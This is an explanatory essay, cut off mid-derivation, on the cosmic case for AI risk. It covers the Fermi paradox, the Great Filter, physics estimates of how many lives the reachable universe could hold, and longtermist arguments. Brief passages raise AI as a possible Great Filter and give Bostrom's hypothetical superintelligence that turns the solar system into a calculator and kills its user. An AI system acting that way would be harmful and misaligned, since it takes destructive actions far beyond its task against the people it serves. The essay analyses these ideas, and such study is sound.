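# The cosmic case for AI risk: the cosmic endowment, the Fermi paradox and the far future

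## What the cosmic case for AI risk claims and where it came from

The cosmic case for AI risk is a group of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could determine the fate of life far beyond Earth. Most writing about the dangers of AI concerns people alive today, who could lose their jobs, their freedom or their lives. The cosmic case also includes everyone who might live later, on other planets and around other stars. Its proponents use astronomy to estimate how many people that could be and to ask why they might never exist. Presenting the stakes of AI in these terms is called cosmic framing. The people who developed it were mostly physicists, astronomers and philosophers, and several of them were thinking about nuclear war or the end of the universe rather than computers.

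### The terms

Several of the terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

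Under the second half of that definition, a world government that halted technology for ever would count, even if people lived on under it. A limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not, in Bostrom's judgement, because humanity could recover from it. The definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be human. Bostrom's list of disasters includes a future in which people survive but never become post-human. Post-humans would be descended from or created by humans but no longer human themselves, and could be biological, mechanical or mixed. Anyone who would be content with a long and ordinary human future therefore disagrees with him, whatever they think about AI.

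The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. *Universe's resources*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it more loosely as the physical resources "currently accessible to humanity". "Ever" is more accurate than "currently", since nobody can use another star today and the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The affectable universe is the region that a signal or ship leaving Earth now could still reach.

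The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where civilizations might arise and the absence of any sign of them. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) named one answer in *The Great Filter*. He reasoned that one or more very improbable steps, which he called the Great Filter, must lie between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads visibly through space.

The Drake equation is an older tool for the same puzzle. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on whether listening for alien radio signals was worth the trouble. Drake, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, recalled that he wanted to know what governs the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, and whether he could put a figure on it. He made that number, N, the product of seven factors:

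N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

According to SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*, Drake compared the calculation to estimating how many students attend a university by multiplying the number who enter each year by the number of years they stay. The first six factors give the number of new civilizations each year, and L corresponds to the length of the stay. The table shows the values that the astronomer Carl Sagan adopted in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963).

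| Factor | Meaning | Value adopted in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| R* | suitable stars that form in the galaxy each year | about 10 |
| fp | share of those stars with planets | about 1 |
| ne | planets per system with conditions fit for life | about 1 |
| fl | share of those planets on which life appears | about 1 |
| fi | share of living planets on which intelligence evolves | about 0.1 |
| fc | share of those on which a detectable technology develops | about 0.1 |
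| L | years for which a civilization stays detectable | about 10 million |

The result is a million civilizations in the galaxy, but most of the inputs were guesses. In 1961, astronomers knew only the rate of star formation. The thousands of planets they have found since 1995 have improved the estimates of fp, the fraction of stars with planets, and, to a lesser degree, ne, the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. The SETI Institute concedes that no study in astronomy or biology can measure L, the length of time a civilization emits detectable signals, because it depends on how aliens behave.

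### Three claims

The cosmic case contains three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that the future could be enormous, so losing it would be an enormous loss. The second is that the lack of any sign of alien civilizations is a warning, since some may have reached humanity's stage and then perished. The third is that machines will succeed humans. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

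The claim about the size of the future rests on a physical premise, that ships or probes could cross the distances between stars and use what they find there, and an ethical one, that the absence of future happy lives is a loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the claim its best-known form and recognized that the ethical premise could be rejected. If only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, can be harmed, and none of them will live to see the stars settled, then Bostrom granted that preventing extinction is very important but not "completely dominating". Whether aliens exist hardly matters to the claim, except that they might already have taken some of the stars. AI hardly matters to it either, since the loss would be as great if an asteroid caused it. A conclusion about AI requires two further premises, that AI could destroy this future and that people can do something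 about it.

Evidence from astronomy and biology bears on the claim about silence, which requires that civilizations arise fairly often, that long-lived ones would do something visible, and that astronomers have looked hard enough to notice. Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, attacked the whole line of thought, calling it a logical fallacy to conclude that aliens cannot exist because nobody has observed them. He is right about the logic, but this objection weakens claims of proof that humanity is alone more than it weakens Hanson's argument, which is about probabilities. Freitas's other complaint, that the record of observations does not support the inference, is harder for either side to dismiss. Even if the argument from silence is sound, it cannot show whether war, disease, ecological collapse or AI destroyed other civilizations.

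Evidence for the claim about succession would come from computer science and economics, and would concern what machines can do, how much they cost, and whether people keep control of them. Succession could also be good or bad. If the machines that replace people lead lives worth having, the cosmic endowment has not been wasted, and some would call the outcome a success. But nearly all the value at stake in the claim about size would be lost if the machines turned the galaxy into computers and no conscious beings were left to enjoy it.

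The claims can also undercut one another. Machines that replaced their makers and spread between stars ought to be as visible as any other civilization. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this difficulty for the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that AI is the Great Filter. AI can explain the lack of visible civilizations only if it destroys the civilization that built it and then either does not spread or dies out too. The Great Filter argument also weakens the appeal to a vast future. If nearly every civilization at humanity's stage fails, humanity probably will too, so anyone who weighs that future by its probability must give it less weight.

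### From Los Alamos to the Great Filter

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his question over lunch at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, probably in the summer of 1950. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) collects letters from the three physicists who ate with him. Emil Konopinski remembered that they had been joking about flying saucers and a magazine cartoon that blamed aliens for New York's missing trash cans. The New Yorker ran that cartoon on 20 May 1950, which is the best evidence for the date. Edward Teller remembered that the question was unexpected, and that everybody laughed because they understood at once that Fermi meant aliens.

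Only Herbert York recalled an argument. In his account, Fermi multiplied the chances of Earth-like planets, life, humans and high technology, and concluded that aliens should have visited long ago. Fermi suggested that they might not have come because interstellar flight was impossible or never worth the effort, or because technological civilizations didn't last long enough. York added that he was hazy about these explanations and that Jones should probably discount them. The only evidence that the idea of the silence as a possible warning goes back to that lunch is therefore York's memory, which he himself doubted and which was written down more than thirty years later.

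The astronomer Michael Hart made the argument rigorous in 1975, and the phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print two years later. Hart calculated that a spacefaring civilization could fill the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age, and inferred from the absence of settlers that there are no extraterrestrials. His conclusion contains no warning for humanity, because if civilizations never arise elsewhere, there is nothing to learn from how they end.

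The warning came from estimates of L, the length of time civilizations last. With Sagan's other six values, N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy at any time, is a tenth of L. Sagan (1963) saw two likely fates. A civilization might destroy itself within a century of learning to communicate across space, in which case N is less than ten. Or it might learn to live with itself and last for more than a hundred million years, in which case N is over ten million. He wrote of a "sober possibility" that L for Earth would be "measured in decades", and the danger he named was weapons of mass destruction. His own value for L, ten million years, was an average that required only a few per cent of civilizations to survive, because those few would last so long. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed a much shorter L and so estimated far fewer civilizations. Neither had any data on L, so their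 estimates were really judgements about the Cold War.

Sagan later named the dangerous period "technological adolescence" in his 1978 essay *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He argued that a single message from space would show that a society can survive it, because the senders had. He thought it much too early to despair over the silence, because astronomers had examined fewer than a thousand stars, about 0.1 per cent of the effort required. But if a thorough search found nothing, he wrote, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters.

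The physicist Freeman Dyson contributed the other half of the cosmic case, which is how much there is to lose. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could survive indefinitely in a universe that expands for ever. He answered with a tentative yes, provided that living things could adapt to ever lower temperatures and run on a finite store of energy. His calculation depended on stated assumptions, including that protons never decay, and it predates the 1998 discovery that the expansion is speeding up. His answer has lasted less well than his premise that any detailed forecast of the universe's distant future has to take life and intelligence into account, which implies that what people do on Earth could affect that future.

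Hanson linked humanity's far future to the absence of visible alien civilizations. His paper lists nine steps: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and an explosion of colonization. Nothing in the visible universe seems to have completed the list, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. If the hard step is in the past, humanity has been lucky and may have a great future, but "we should fear for our future" if it lies between the present and the explosion of colonization.

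Sagan thought a radio message from another civilization would be encouraging, since it would come from survivors. For Hanson, the same message would mean that reaching the radio stage is easy, so whatever prevents civilizations from filling the sky probably comes later, and humanity has yet to face it. They disagree because Sagan could imagine mature civilizations that stay at home and broadcast, while Hanson expected at least a few members of any competitive society to colonize, and thought a few would be enough to fill the sky. Hanson nevertheless guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological past.

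### How AI entered the argument

Early writing on the Great Filter discussed AI but did not treat it as the filter. In September 1996, a mailing list contributor who signed as Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead, and that AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain "ruthless systems" or everything would collapse. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that a future filter would leave humanity about a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting a wave of colonization, and that people should then become "obsessively focused" on avoiding disasters. This exchange is an early link between AI and the filter, though perhaps not the earliest. In his 1998 paper, Hanson gave nuclear war and ecological collapse as the dangers. He described machine intelligence as a colonist, small and fast enough to make star travel practical.

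Bostrom discussed both AI and the Great Filter in a 2002 paper without quite connecting them. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth in his list of causes of sudden extinction, which he ranked roughly by probability. It follows the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. His example is a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, converts the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The Great Filter appears later, in a section on indirect ways to estimate humanity's chances. Biologists know of enough improbable steps in the past, he wrote, that filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about the future. His reasons for fearing superintelligence came from thinking about goals and programming, and they would be just as strong if alien civilizations were common.

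A year later, *Astronomical Waste* described how much humanity could lose. In it, Bostrom called unused starlight a loss of "our great common endowment of negentropy" (roughly, energy that can still do work) and concluded that humanity should put safety ahead of speed. The paper singles out no particular threat. It mentions anything like superintelligence only in the hope that a technological "singularity" might let people now alive survive long enough to enjoy the stars. The familiar cosmic case for AI risk takes the danger from the earlier paper and the size of the loss from *Astronomical Waste*.

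The ideas then reached a wider public. Bostrom wrote about the Great Filter in the magazine Technology Review, and Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) discussed his article for readers interested in space. Later, the physicist Max Tegmark and the astronomer Martin Rees, whose 1969 paper on a collapsing universe Dyson had cited, wrote popular books that considered AI in the context of the same long future.

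### What would show whether the framing helped

The cosmic arguments may have strengthened the case for taking AI risk seriously, or they may have made it look speculative. Worries about the respectability of such subjects are older than the debate about AI. Dyson noticed that physicists who wrote about the end of the universe used "an apologetic or jocular style", as though begging not to be taken seriously. Bostrom listed the "speculative nature" of existential risk among the reasons so few scholars had studied it.

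Individual reactions to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) are weak evidence of whether the cosmic case persuaded people, because the same reaction can support opposite conclusions. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, reported that the book had become a best-seller, but also called the intelligence explosion at its centre "a speculative event". An academic journal published a full review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). But the book covers much besides the cosmic endowment, including long arguments about how machines might acquire dangerous goals, and neither its sales nor its reviews can show which part persuaded readers.

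Experiments come closest to isolating the argument's effect on readers. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about either AI and the future of the universe or AI and people now alive, then compare their answers. They would need to ask about credibility as well as concern, since a reader can find a danger both graver and less believable. Surveys of the general public are weaker evidence because they can show that people worry about AI, or that few of them think about distant generations, but not that a particular argument influenced them.

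Open letters, company statements and policy papers show where advocates used the cosmic framing and where they left it out. An omission may suggest that they thought it would fail, since people trying to persuade a government tend to drop arguments they expect to fail, but they may also have lacked space or never believed it. Published criticism gives reasons, which polls rarely do. But the people who write reviews and rebuttals are a small and argumentative group, and a critic who calls the cosmic case science fiction might have rejected a plainer version too. The most informative critics are therefore those who accept that AI is dangerous but still object to the cosmic framing.

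## Physics calculations of how much of the universe life could use

The claim that the future could be enormous starts from physicists' estimates of the size of the cosmic endowment. In the best-known estimate, from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 human lives as minds emulated on computers. He multiplied the number of reachable stars by the power of a star and the efficiency of a near-perfect computer, then divided by the computing needed for one life. Astronomers have measured some of these quantities well, but others are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of a million.

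### Why expansion sets a limit

Distant galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Astronomers call the unknown cause of this acceleration dark energy. According to *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2026), the leading candidate is a cosmological constant, which could be the energy of empty space. Its density stays the same as space grows, so it eventually dominates everything else, and the distances between groups of galaxies then double about every 12 billion years.

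Steady doubling puts a limit on travel, even for light. Imagine a map of the galaxies as they are spaced today. A light ray leaving Earth crosses a certain stretch of the map while distances double once. During the next doubling it crosses only half as much, because every gap has become twice as wide, then a quarter as much, and so on. The stretches add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. In symbols, the distance is

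D = c ∫ dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light and a(t), the scale factor, is the size of the gaps at time t compared with today. If a(t) doubled every 12 billion years from now on, D would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, did the full calculation and got 16.5 billion. His answer is smaller because the expansion rate is still somewhat above its final value.

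Ord named the region inside that radius of 16.5 billion light years the affectable universe. He complained that many discussions instead use the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Astronomers can see that far because the light set out when the universe was young and distances were smaller. The affectable universe has (16.5/46.4)^3, or about 4.5 per cent, of the observable universe's volume, so more than 95 per cent of the observable universe is already out of reach. Ord estimated that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe.

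The affectable universe shrinks by about one light year in radius every year, and about three galaxies become unreachable. That is a huge loss in absolute terms, but only about one part in five billion of the total. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would mean losing 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent.

Gravity holds some galaxies together against the expansion of the universe. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has 55 members by Ord's count. In about 150 billion years, light leaving the Local Group will no longer be able to reach even its nearest neighbours, and every other group will become isolated at around the same time. Earlier estimates range from 100 to 175 billion years. Small stars will still be burning then, so isolation would not end a civilization, but it would limit each settlement to the galaxies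 in its own group.

### If dark energy is changing

All these limits assume that dark energy is constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 for a cosmological constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the reachable region is still finite, though larger. If w is above −1/3, the acceleration stops, there is no limit to how far light can reach, and a traveller with enough time could get to any galaxy. If w is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip".

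When Ord wrote, the best measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. In 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. A small departure from −1 would change the limits only modestly. With w fixed at −0.9, the integral above gives a radius of about 19 billion light years and a volume about 60 per cent larger than with w at −1.

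A large departure from w = −1 would matter far more. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl 2013) expresses the limit on travel as a redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, which increases with distance. With w = −1, a rocket on a one-way trip could reach a galaxy that astronomers now see at a redshift of 1.7. With w = −0.6, the limit is a redshift of 83, which is farther than any galaxy they have seen. How far life could travel therefore depends on what dark energy does over the next hundred billion years, which measurements of its past can only suggest. If dark energy keeps weakening, Ord's figures are too low, and the cosmic endowment is larger than its advocates have claimed.

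### Probes that copy themselves

Light sent out today can reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and the region within that distance is called the affectable universe. A ship that maintains a fraction F of light speed can reach a fraction F of that distance, and therefore F^3 of the volume. At 10 per cent of light speed, a civilization could reach a thousandth of the affectable universe. Below about 0.2 per cent, a ship leaving Earth could not escape the Milky Way's gravity. A coasting ship also loses speed as space expands, which Ord estimated could reduce its range by up to half.

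Nobody could build and launch a separate ship from Earth for every star, so the usual proposal is a self-copying probe, an idea that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. The probe would land on an asteroid or planet, mine it, build copies of itself and send them on to other stars. If every probe made two copies, the 37th generation would number more than 100 billion, about one for each star in the Milky Way. The home planet would have to launch only the first few. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives 650,000 years as the shortest time for probes at a tenth of light speed to spread through the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler thought this spread would be unstoppable once it began.

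Max Tegmark argued that AI makes this kind of settlement much easier. In 1984 the physicist Robert Forward had designed a ship with a vast, thin sail pushed by a solar-powered laser, and calculated that it could carry people the four light years to Alpha Centauri in 40 years. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark proposed sending a robot instead of people. Without life support, the craft need only be big enough for this "seed probe", which would build an antenna when it arrived. The home civilization would then transmit blueprints at the speed of light, and the robot would use them to build everything else, including lasers to launch more probes. The machines could also grow people from transmitted DNA or, more speculatively, assemble adults with memories scanned on Earth.

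In one example he gave, a probe takes 20 years to travel 10 light years, and its machines take another 10 years to build new lasers and probes. The frontier of the settled region then advances 10 light years every 30 years, or at a third of the speed of light. At that average speed, settlers could reach one twenty-seventh of the affectable volume, or about 700 million galaxies. Between galaxies, the frontier would move at nearly the speed of the probes, because a ten-year stop adds little to a journey of millions of years. With Forward's slower sail, which averages a tenth of light speed, the frontier would move at 9 per cent of light speed if probes again stopped for ten years after every 10 light years.

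Tegmark concluded that intergalactic settlement would be possible after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, and that the remaining question is how fast it could go. He argued that sending machines instead of people removes the heaviest and most fragile cargo, and that a superintelligence could invent whatever technology is still missing. The first argument is good and doesn't depend on superintelligence. The second assumes that a clever enough designer can build any machine that physics allows. That may be true, but nobody has yet made a robot that can turn an asteroid into a working copy of itself.

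Ord also noted that a craft would have to survive millions of years between galaxies, withstand collisions with dust at enormous speed, and then slow down with little or no fuel. He thought this would take very impressive engineering and would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood travellers. Heyl calculated that a rocket accelerating at a comfortable one g could cover 99 per cent of the maximum distance in about a century of its passengers' time, because time slows down for them near the speed of light. But at top speed each kilogram of the ship would carry as much energy as 14 billion kilograms of matter converted entirely into energy, and Heyl did not work out where the fuel would come from.

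In *How many lives does the future hold?*, the philosopher Toby Newberry (2021) accepted that theoretical studies of intergalactic travel deserve less weight than the evidence for travel between stars, which the Voyager probes have already begun. He still thought it "unduly sceptical" to call intergalactic travel close to impossible. That seems right for machines, given how much time they would have, but it is a judgement about engineering. The known laws of physics show only that such travel is possible in principle.

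### The route to 10^58 lives

Bostrom began by estimating how many stars self-copying probes could reach before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach. He put the number of the order of 10^18 for probes travelling at half the speed of light and 10^20 at 99 per cent. The EA Forum contributors Pablo and Leo give the same range in their account of the estimate. Doubling the speed should multiply the reachable volume by about eight. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because expansion slows a coasting probe much more if it was launched at half the speed of light than at 99 per cent.

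Bostrom then estimated how many biological people those stars could support. He assumed that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, and that a life lasts a century. Each planet would support 10^16 lives, and 10^19 planets would support 10^35. He considered this far too low, since people could also live in huge rotating cylinders built from dismantled planets.

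Computers would allow many more. Their power would come from a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Dyson described the idea in 1960, and Tegmark credits Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker* with inspiring it. Dyson imagined rebuilding Jupiter as a shell around the Sun, but Tegmark describes a less demanding version in which separate habitats, each on its own orbit, form rings. Either kind would have to correct its position constantly and deal with stray comets. A complete sphere around the Sun would collect about 4 × 10^26 watts, tens of trillions of times the power humanity uses.

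In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived a limit on how much computing a given amount of energy allows. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the limit at 300 kelvin, a warm day on Earth, as 3.5 × 10^13 bit operations per erg, or 3.5 × 10^20 per joule. At that rate, the Sun's output could power about 10^47 operations per second.

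| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable stars | probes at 99 per cent of light speed | 10^20 |
| Computing per star | 4 × 10^26 watts × 3.5 × 10^20 operations per joule | 10^47 operations per second |
| Computing for all stars | 10^20 × 10^47 | 10^67 operations per second |
| Total computing | 10^67 × 10^18 seconds of starlight | 10^85 operations |
| Cost of one life | about 10^18 operations per second for 100 years | 10^27 operations |
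| Emulated lives | 10^85 ÷ 10^27 | 10^58 |

*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter of the book, has the same totals of 10^85 operations and 10^58 lives.

The astronomical part of the calculation holds up well. Bostrom overestimated the light per star by treating every star as a copy of the Sun, although most are smaller and much dimmer. He also underestimated the number of stars, counting 10^20 where Ord put between 10^21 and 10^23 in the affectable universe. The two errors roughly cancel, and Bostrom's stars would produce 4 × 10^46 watts in total, the same as Ord's figure for all the starlight in the affectable universe. The 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years, is only about three times as long as the Sun will shine.

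Starlight is also a poor way to get energy out of matter. Tegmark notes that the Sun will convert only about 0.08 per cent of its mass into usable energy. Matter spiralling into a black hole radiates far more, from 5.7 per cent of its mass up to 42 per cent if the hole spins as fast as possible. A civilization that could feed black holes and collect the radiation might therefore have hundreds of times the energy Bostrom estimated. But Ord points out that 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless.

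Bostrom's assumptions about computing are more speculative than his astronomy. He assumes a computer that works close to Landauer's limit, and he counts one bit operation as one step in emulating a brain. A single step of ordinary arithmetic takes hundreds or thousands of bit operations, so the second assumption alone could make his total 100 to 1,000 times too high. By his figures, an emulated person would run on about 0.003 watts, while a living brain needs about 20 watts.

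Physics does leave room for better machines. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a limit on computing speed. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is 5 × 10^50 operations per second, more than Bostrom calculated for a whole Dyson sphere. The two limits don't conflict, because Lloyd's applies to how fast a system can change state, which need not use up any energy, while Landauer's is the minimum energy needed to erase information. Bostrom assumed a computer that constantly erases information, so he chose the more cautious limit.

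Tegmark described a more practical version of Lloyd's computer, which would store one bit per atom and perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. That is still 31 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) faster than the processor in his laptop. In *The future of growth*, Vinding used the same physics to argue that growth has a limit. If computing power kept doubling every two years, which Lloyd thought highly unlikely, it would reach Lloyd's limit in about 250 years, and growth would then have to stop.

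The least certain step is estimating how much computation a mind requires. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* quotes estimates of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. At the low end, the total would rise above 10^61 lives. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes fewer operations per brain than Bostrom does, but also a much weaker computer, with 10^42 operations per second for each star, and arrives at 10^54 years of good-quality life. Bostrom's figure is equivalent to 10^60 years, which is a million times larger, although both use the same method.

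None of these estimates is evidence that an emulated brain would be conscious. If emulated brains would not be conscious, running them for 10^85 operations would produce no lives.

### Waiting for the cold

Under Landauer's limit, erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is getting colder. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin. Ord calculated that in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of space will reach a floor of 10^-30 kelvin. A civilization that stored its energy until then could in principle perform about 10^30 times as many operations with that energy as it could today. Ord called this an upper bound, because hardware may not work in such cold, and noted that other researchers doubt that waiting would help.

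If cold makes energy last longer, perhaps it could last for ever. Dyson had thought so in 1979, and his reasoning was ingenious. He assumed that a living thing's rate of thought falls in proportion to its temperature T, while its use of energy falls as T^2. By cooling down, it gets more thought out of every joule. The difficulty is waste heat. The rate at which a cold body can radiate heat falls as T^3, so below a certain temperature it can no longer get rid of the heat it makes. Dyson's solution was hibernation. Suppose that temperature falls with time as t^-p, and that life stays awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T. Then:

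total thought ∝ ∫ t^-2p dt, which is infinite if p ≤ 1/2

total energy ∝ ∫ t^-3p dt, which is finite if p > 1/3

For any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2, life could think for ever on a limited supply of fuel.

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life cannot think forever on a finite store of energy if dark energy is constant. Accelerating expansion fills space with a very faint radiation whose temperature never falls. Life cannot stay colder than its surroundings without a refrigerator, which needs energy. Once the temperature stops falling, every thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store allows only a finite number of thoughts.

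Krauss and Starkman went on to argue that life cannot be eternal in any expanding universe. A civilization could gather only a finite amount of energy, even if the universe held an infinite amount. Hibernating creatures would need alarm clocks, which use power and eventually break. Computers that never erase anything could avoid using the energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasing data. But a finite machine has a finite memory, so life without erasure would be what they called an "eternal reshuffling of the same data", with no room for new observations once the memory was full.

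This wider argument is less secure. It assumes that consciousness is a kind of computation, and Krauss and Starkman acknowledged that exotic physics, such as artificially created "baby universes", might let life escape their limits. Ord, writing two decades later, thought that Dyson's plan "may just be possible" if w turned out to be above −1/3. Bostrom's total isn't affected, because he counted only the energy of stars that burn out long before the limits apply, at 10^50 to 10^100 years. If Krauss and Starkman are right, the cosmic endowment is finite, and so is the number of lives that could be at stake.

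### What happens to the total without digital minds or distant stars

Without digital minds, Bostrom's total falls by 23 orders of magnitude, from 10^58 to 10^35. Much of that gap arises because he assumes that biological people live on the surfaces of planets, which catch hardly any of their star's light, while digital people use all of it. Newberry assumed that biological people could live in artificial habitats throughout each planetary system and use all of the star's output. He also gave each digital mind 20 watts, the same as a brain, and allowed such minds only 1 per cent of the starlight. On these assumptions, digital minds add about nine orders of magnitude.

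The table lists Newberry's totals, which are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, alongside the results of Bostrom's digital calculation when limited to a single star or to the 10^11 stars of the Milky Way.

| Where settlement stops | Biological lives (Newberry) | Digital lives (Newberry) | Digital lives (Bostrom's method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 | – |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 10^30 | 10^38 |
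| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 | 10^49 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 | 10^58 |

If people or machines never leave the solar system, Bostrom's total falls by 20 orders of magnitude. By comparison, the uncertainty about dark energy hardly matters unless w rises well above −1. A rival civilization that had already taken half the galaxies would reduce the total by less than one order of magnitude. The total depends mainly on whether anyone travels between stars and whether computers can have minds, and astronomical observations cannot settle either question.

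Bostrom's figures all describe what could exist, without accounting for how likely it is. Newberry tried to include the odds by imagining an extremely conservative reader who gives settlement of the solar system a chance of 1 in 10,000, gives no chance to anything beyond it, and expects digital minds to receive a trillionth of all resources. He reported that even this reader should expect 10^28 lives. That appears to be a mistake. Multiplying 10^27 lives by 1 in 10,000 gives 10^23, and the digital minds add almost nothing, so the corrected figure is 100,000 times smaller, though still immense.

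His estimate for a future on Earth does not depend on spaceships or conscious computers. It assumes the population stays at about 11 billion and humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. The result is 10^14 lives, a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

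## Moral arguments from the size of the future

Physics might allow 10^14 or 10^58 future lives, but these matter to present choices only if their absence would be a loss and people alive today can change the odds. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 forum post by the philosopher William MacAskill, defines a stronger version, in which the value of an action depends primarily on its effects on the very long-run future. Many arguments for either version draw on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 paper that recommends caution after first seeming to recommend haste.

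### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom began with what humanity loses by waiting. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, because other civilizations are more likely to have settled parts of a larger region before humans arrive. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations per second, and that a human mind needs 10^17:

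10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at any one time

If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer per second. For readers who doubt that computers could have minds, he also imagined 10^10 biological people around each star, in which case each second of delay means more than 10^13 fewer lives.

Turning those numbers into a moral loss requires three more premises. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom thought likely in any civilization able to settle a supercluster. Their value must add up, so that a happy life counts just as much when many others exist. And it must not matter when a life takes place. He thought the conclusion could still hold if the last two premises were relaxed somewhat, but it allows very little discounting of future lives. At 1 per cent a year, 10^38 lives lived ten thousand years from now would together count for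 less than one life today.

So far the argument favours speed. But a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that a settled future would last until a date T years from now, that every year of it is equally valuable, and that humanity has a chance p of reaching it. A delay of d years that raises this chance by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(p + 0.01)(T − d) > pT, or d < 0.01T / (p + 0.01)

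In a future of a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years if survival was already 99 per cent likely, and almost 20 million if it was 50 per cent likely. Bostrom's figure was "over 10 million years". The expansion of the universe hardly changes this, since Ord estimates that it would take about 50 million years to carry 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

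The number of lives cancels out when comparing safety with speed. Safety matters more whether the supercluster could hold 10^38 people or 10^23, because the future is much longer than any delay people could cause. The totals matter only when someone compares reducing existential risk with another good cause, such as curing malaria.

Bostrom's conclusion is weaker for people who count only those who already exist. If none of them will live to use the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster he compared with world poverty and disease. But he put the chance that some of them would live long enough to do so at 1 per cent or more. They might then gain billions of years of life, so they would have equally strong interests in avoiding extinction and in reaching the stars before they died of old age.

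### Why high risk makes the future worth less

Bostrom's calculation treats survival as a test that humanity passes once. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *High risk, low reward* that humanity may have to pass it again every century. Let each century be worth v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + ... = v(1 − r)/r

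The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value, v, and the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

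fr × v/r = fv

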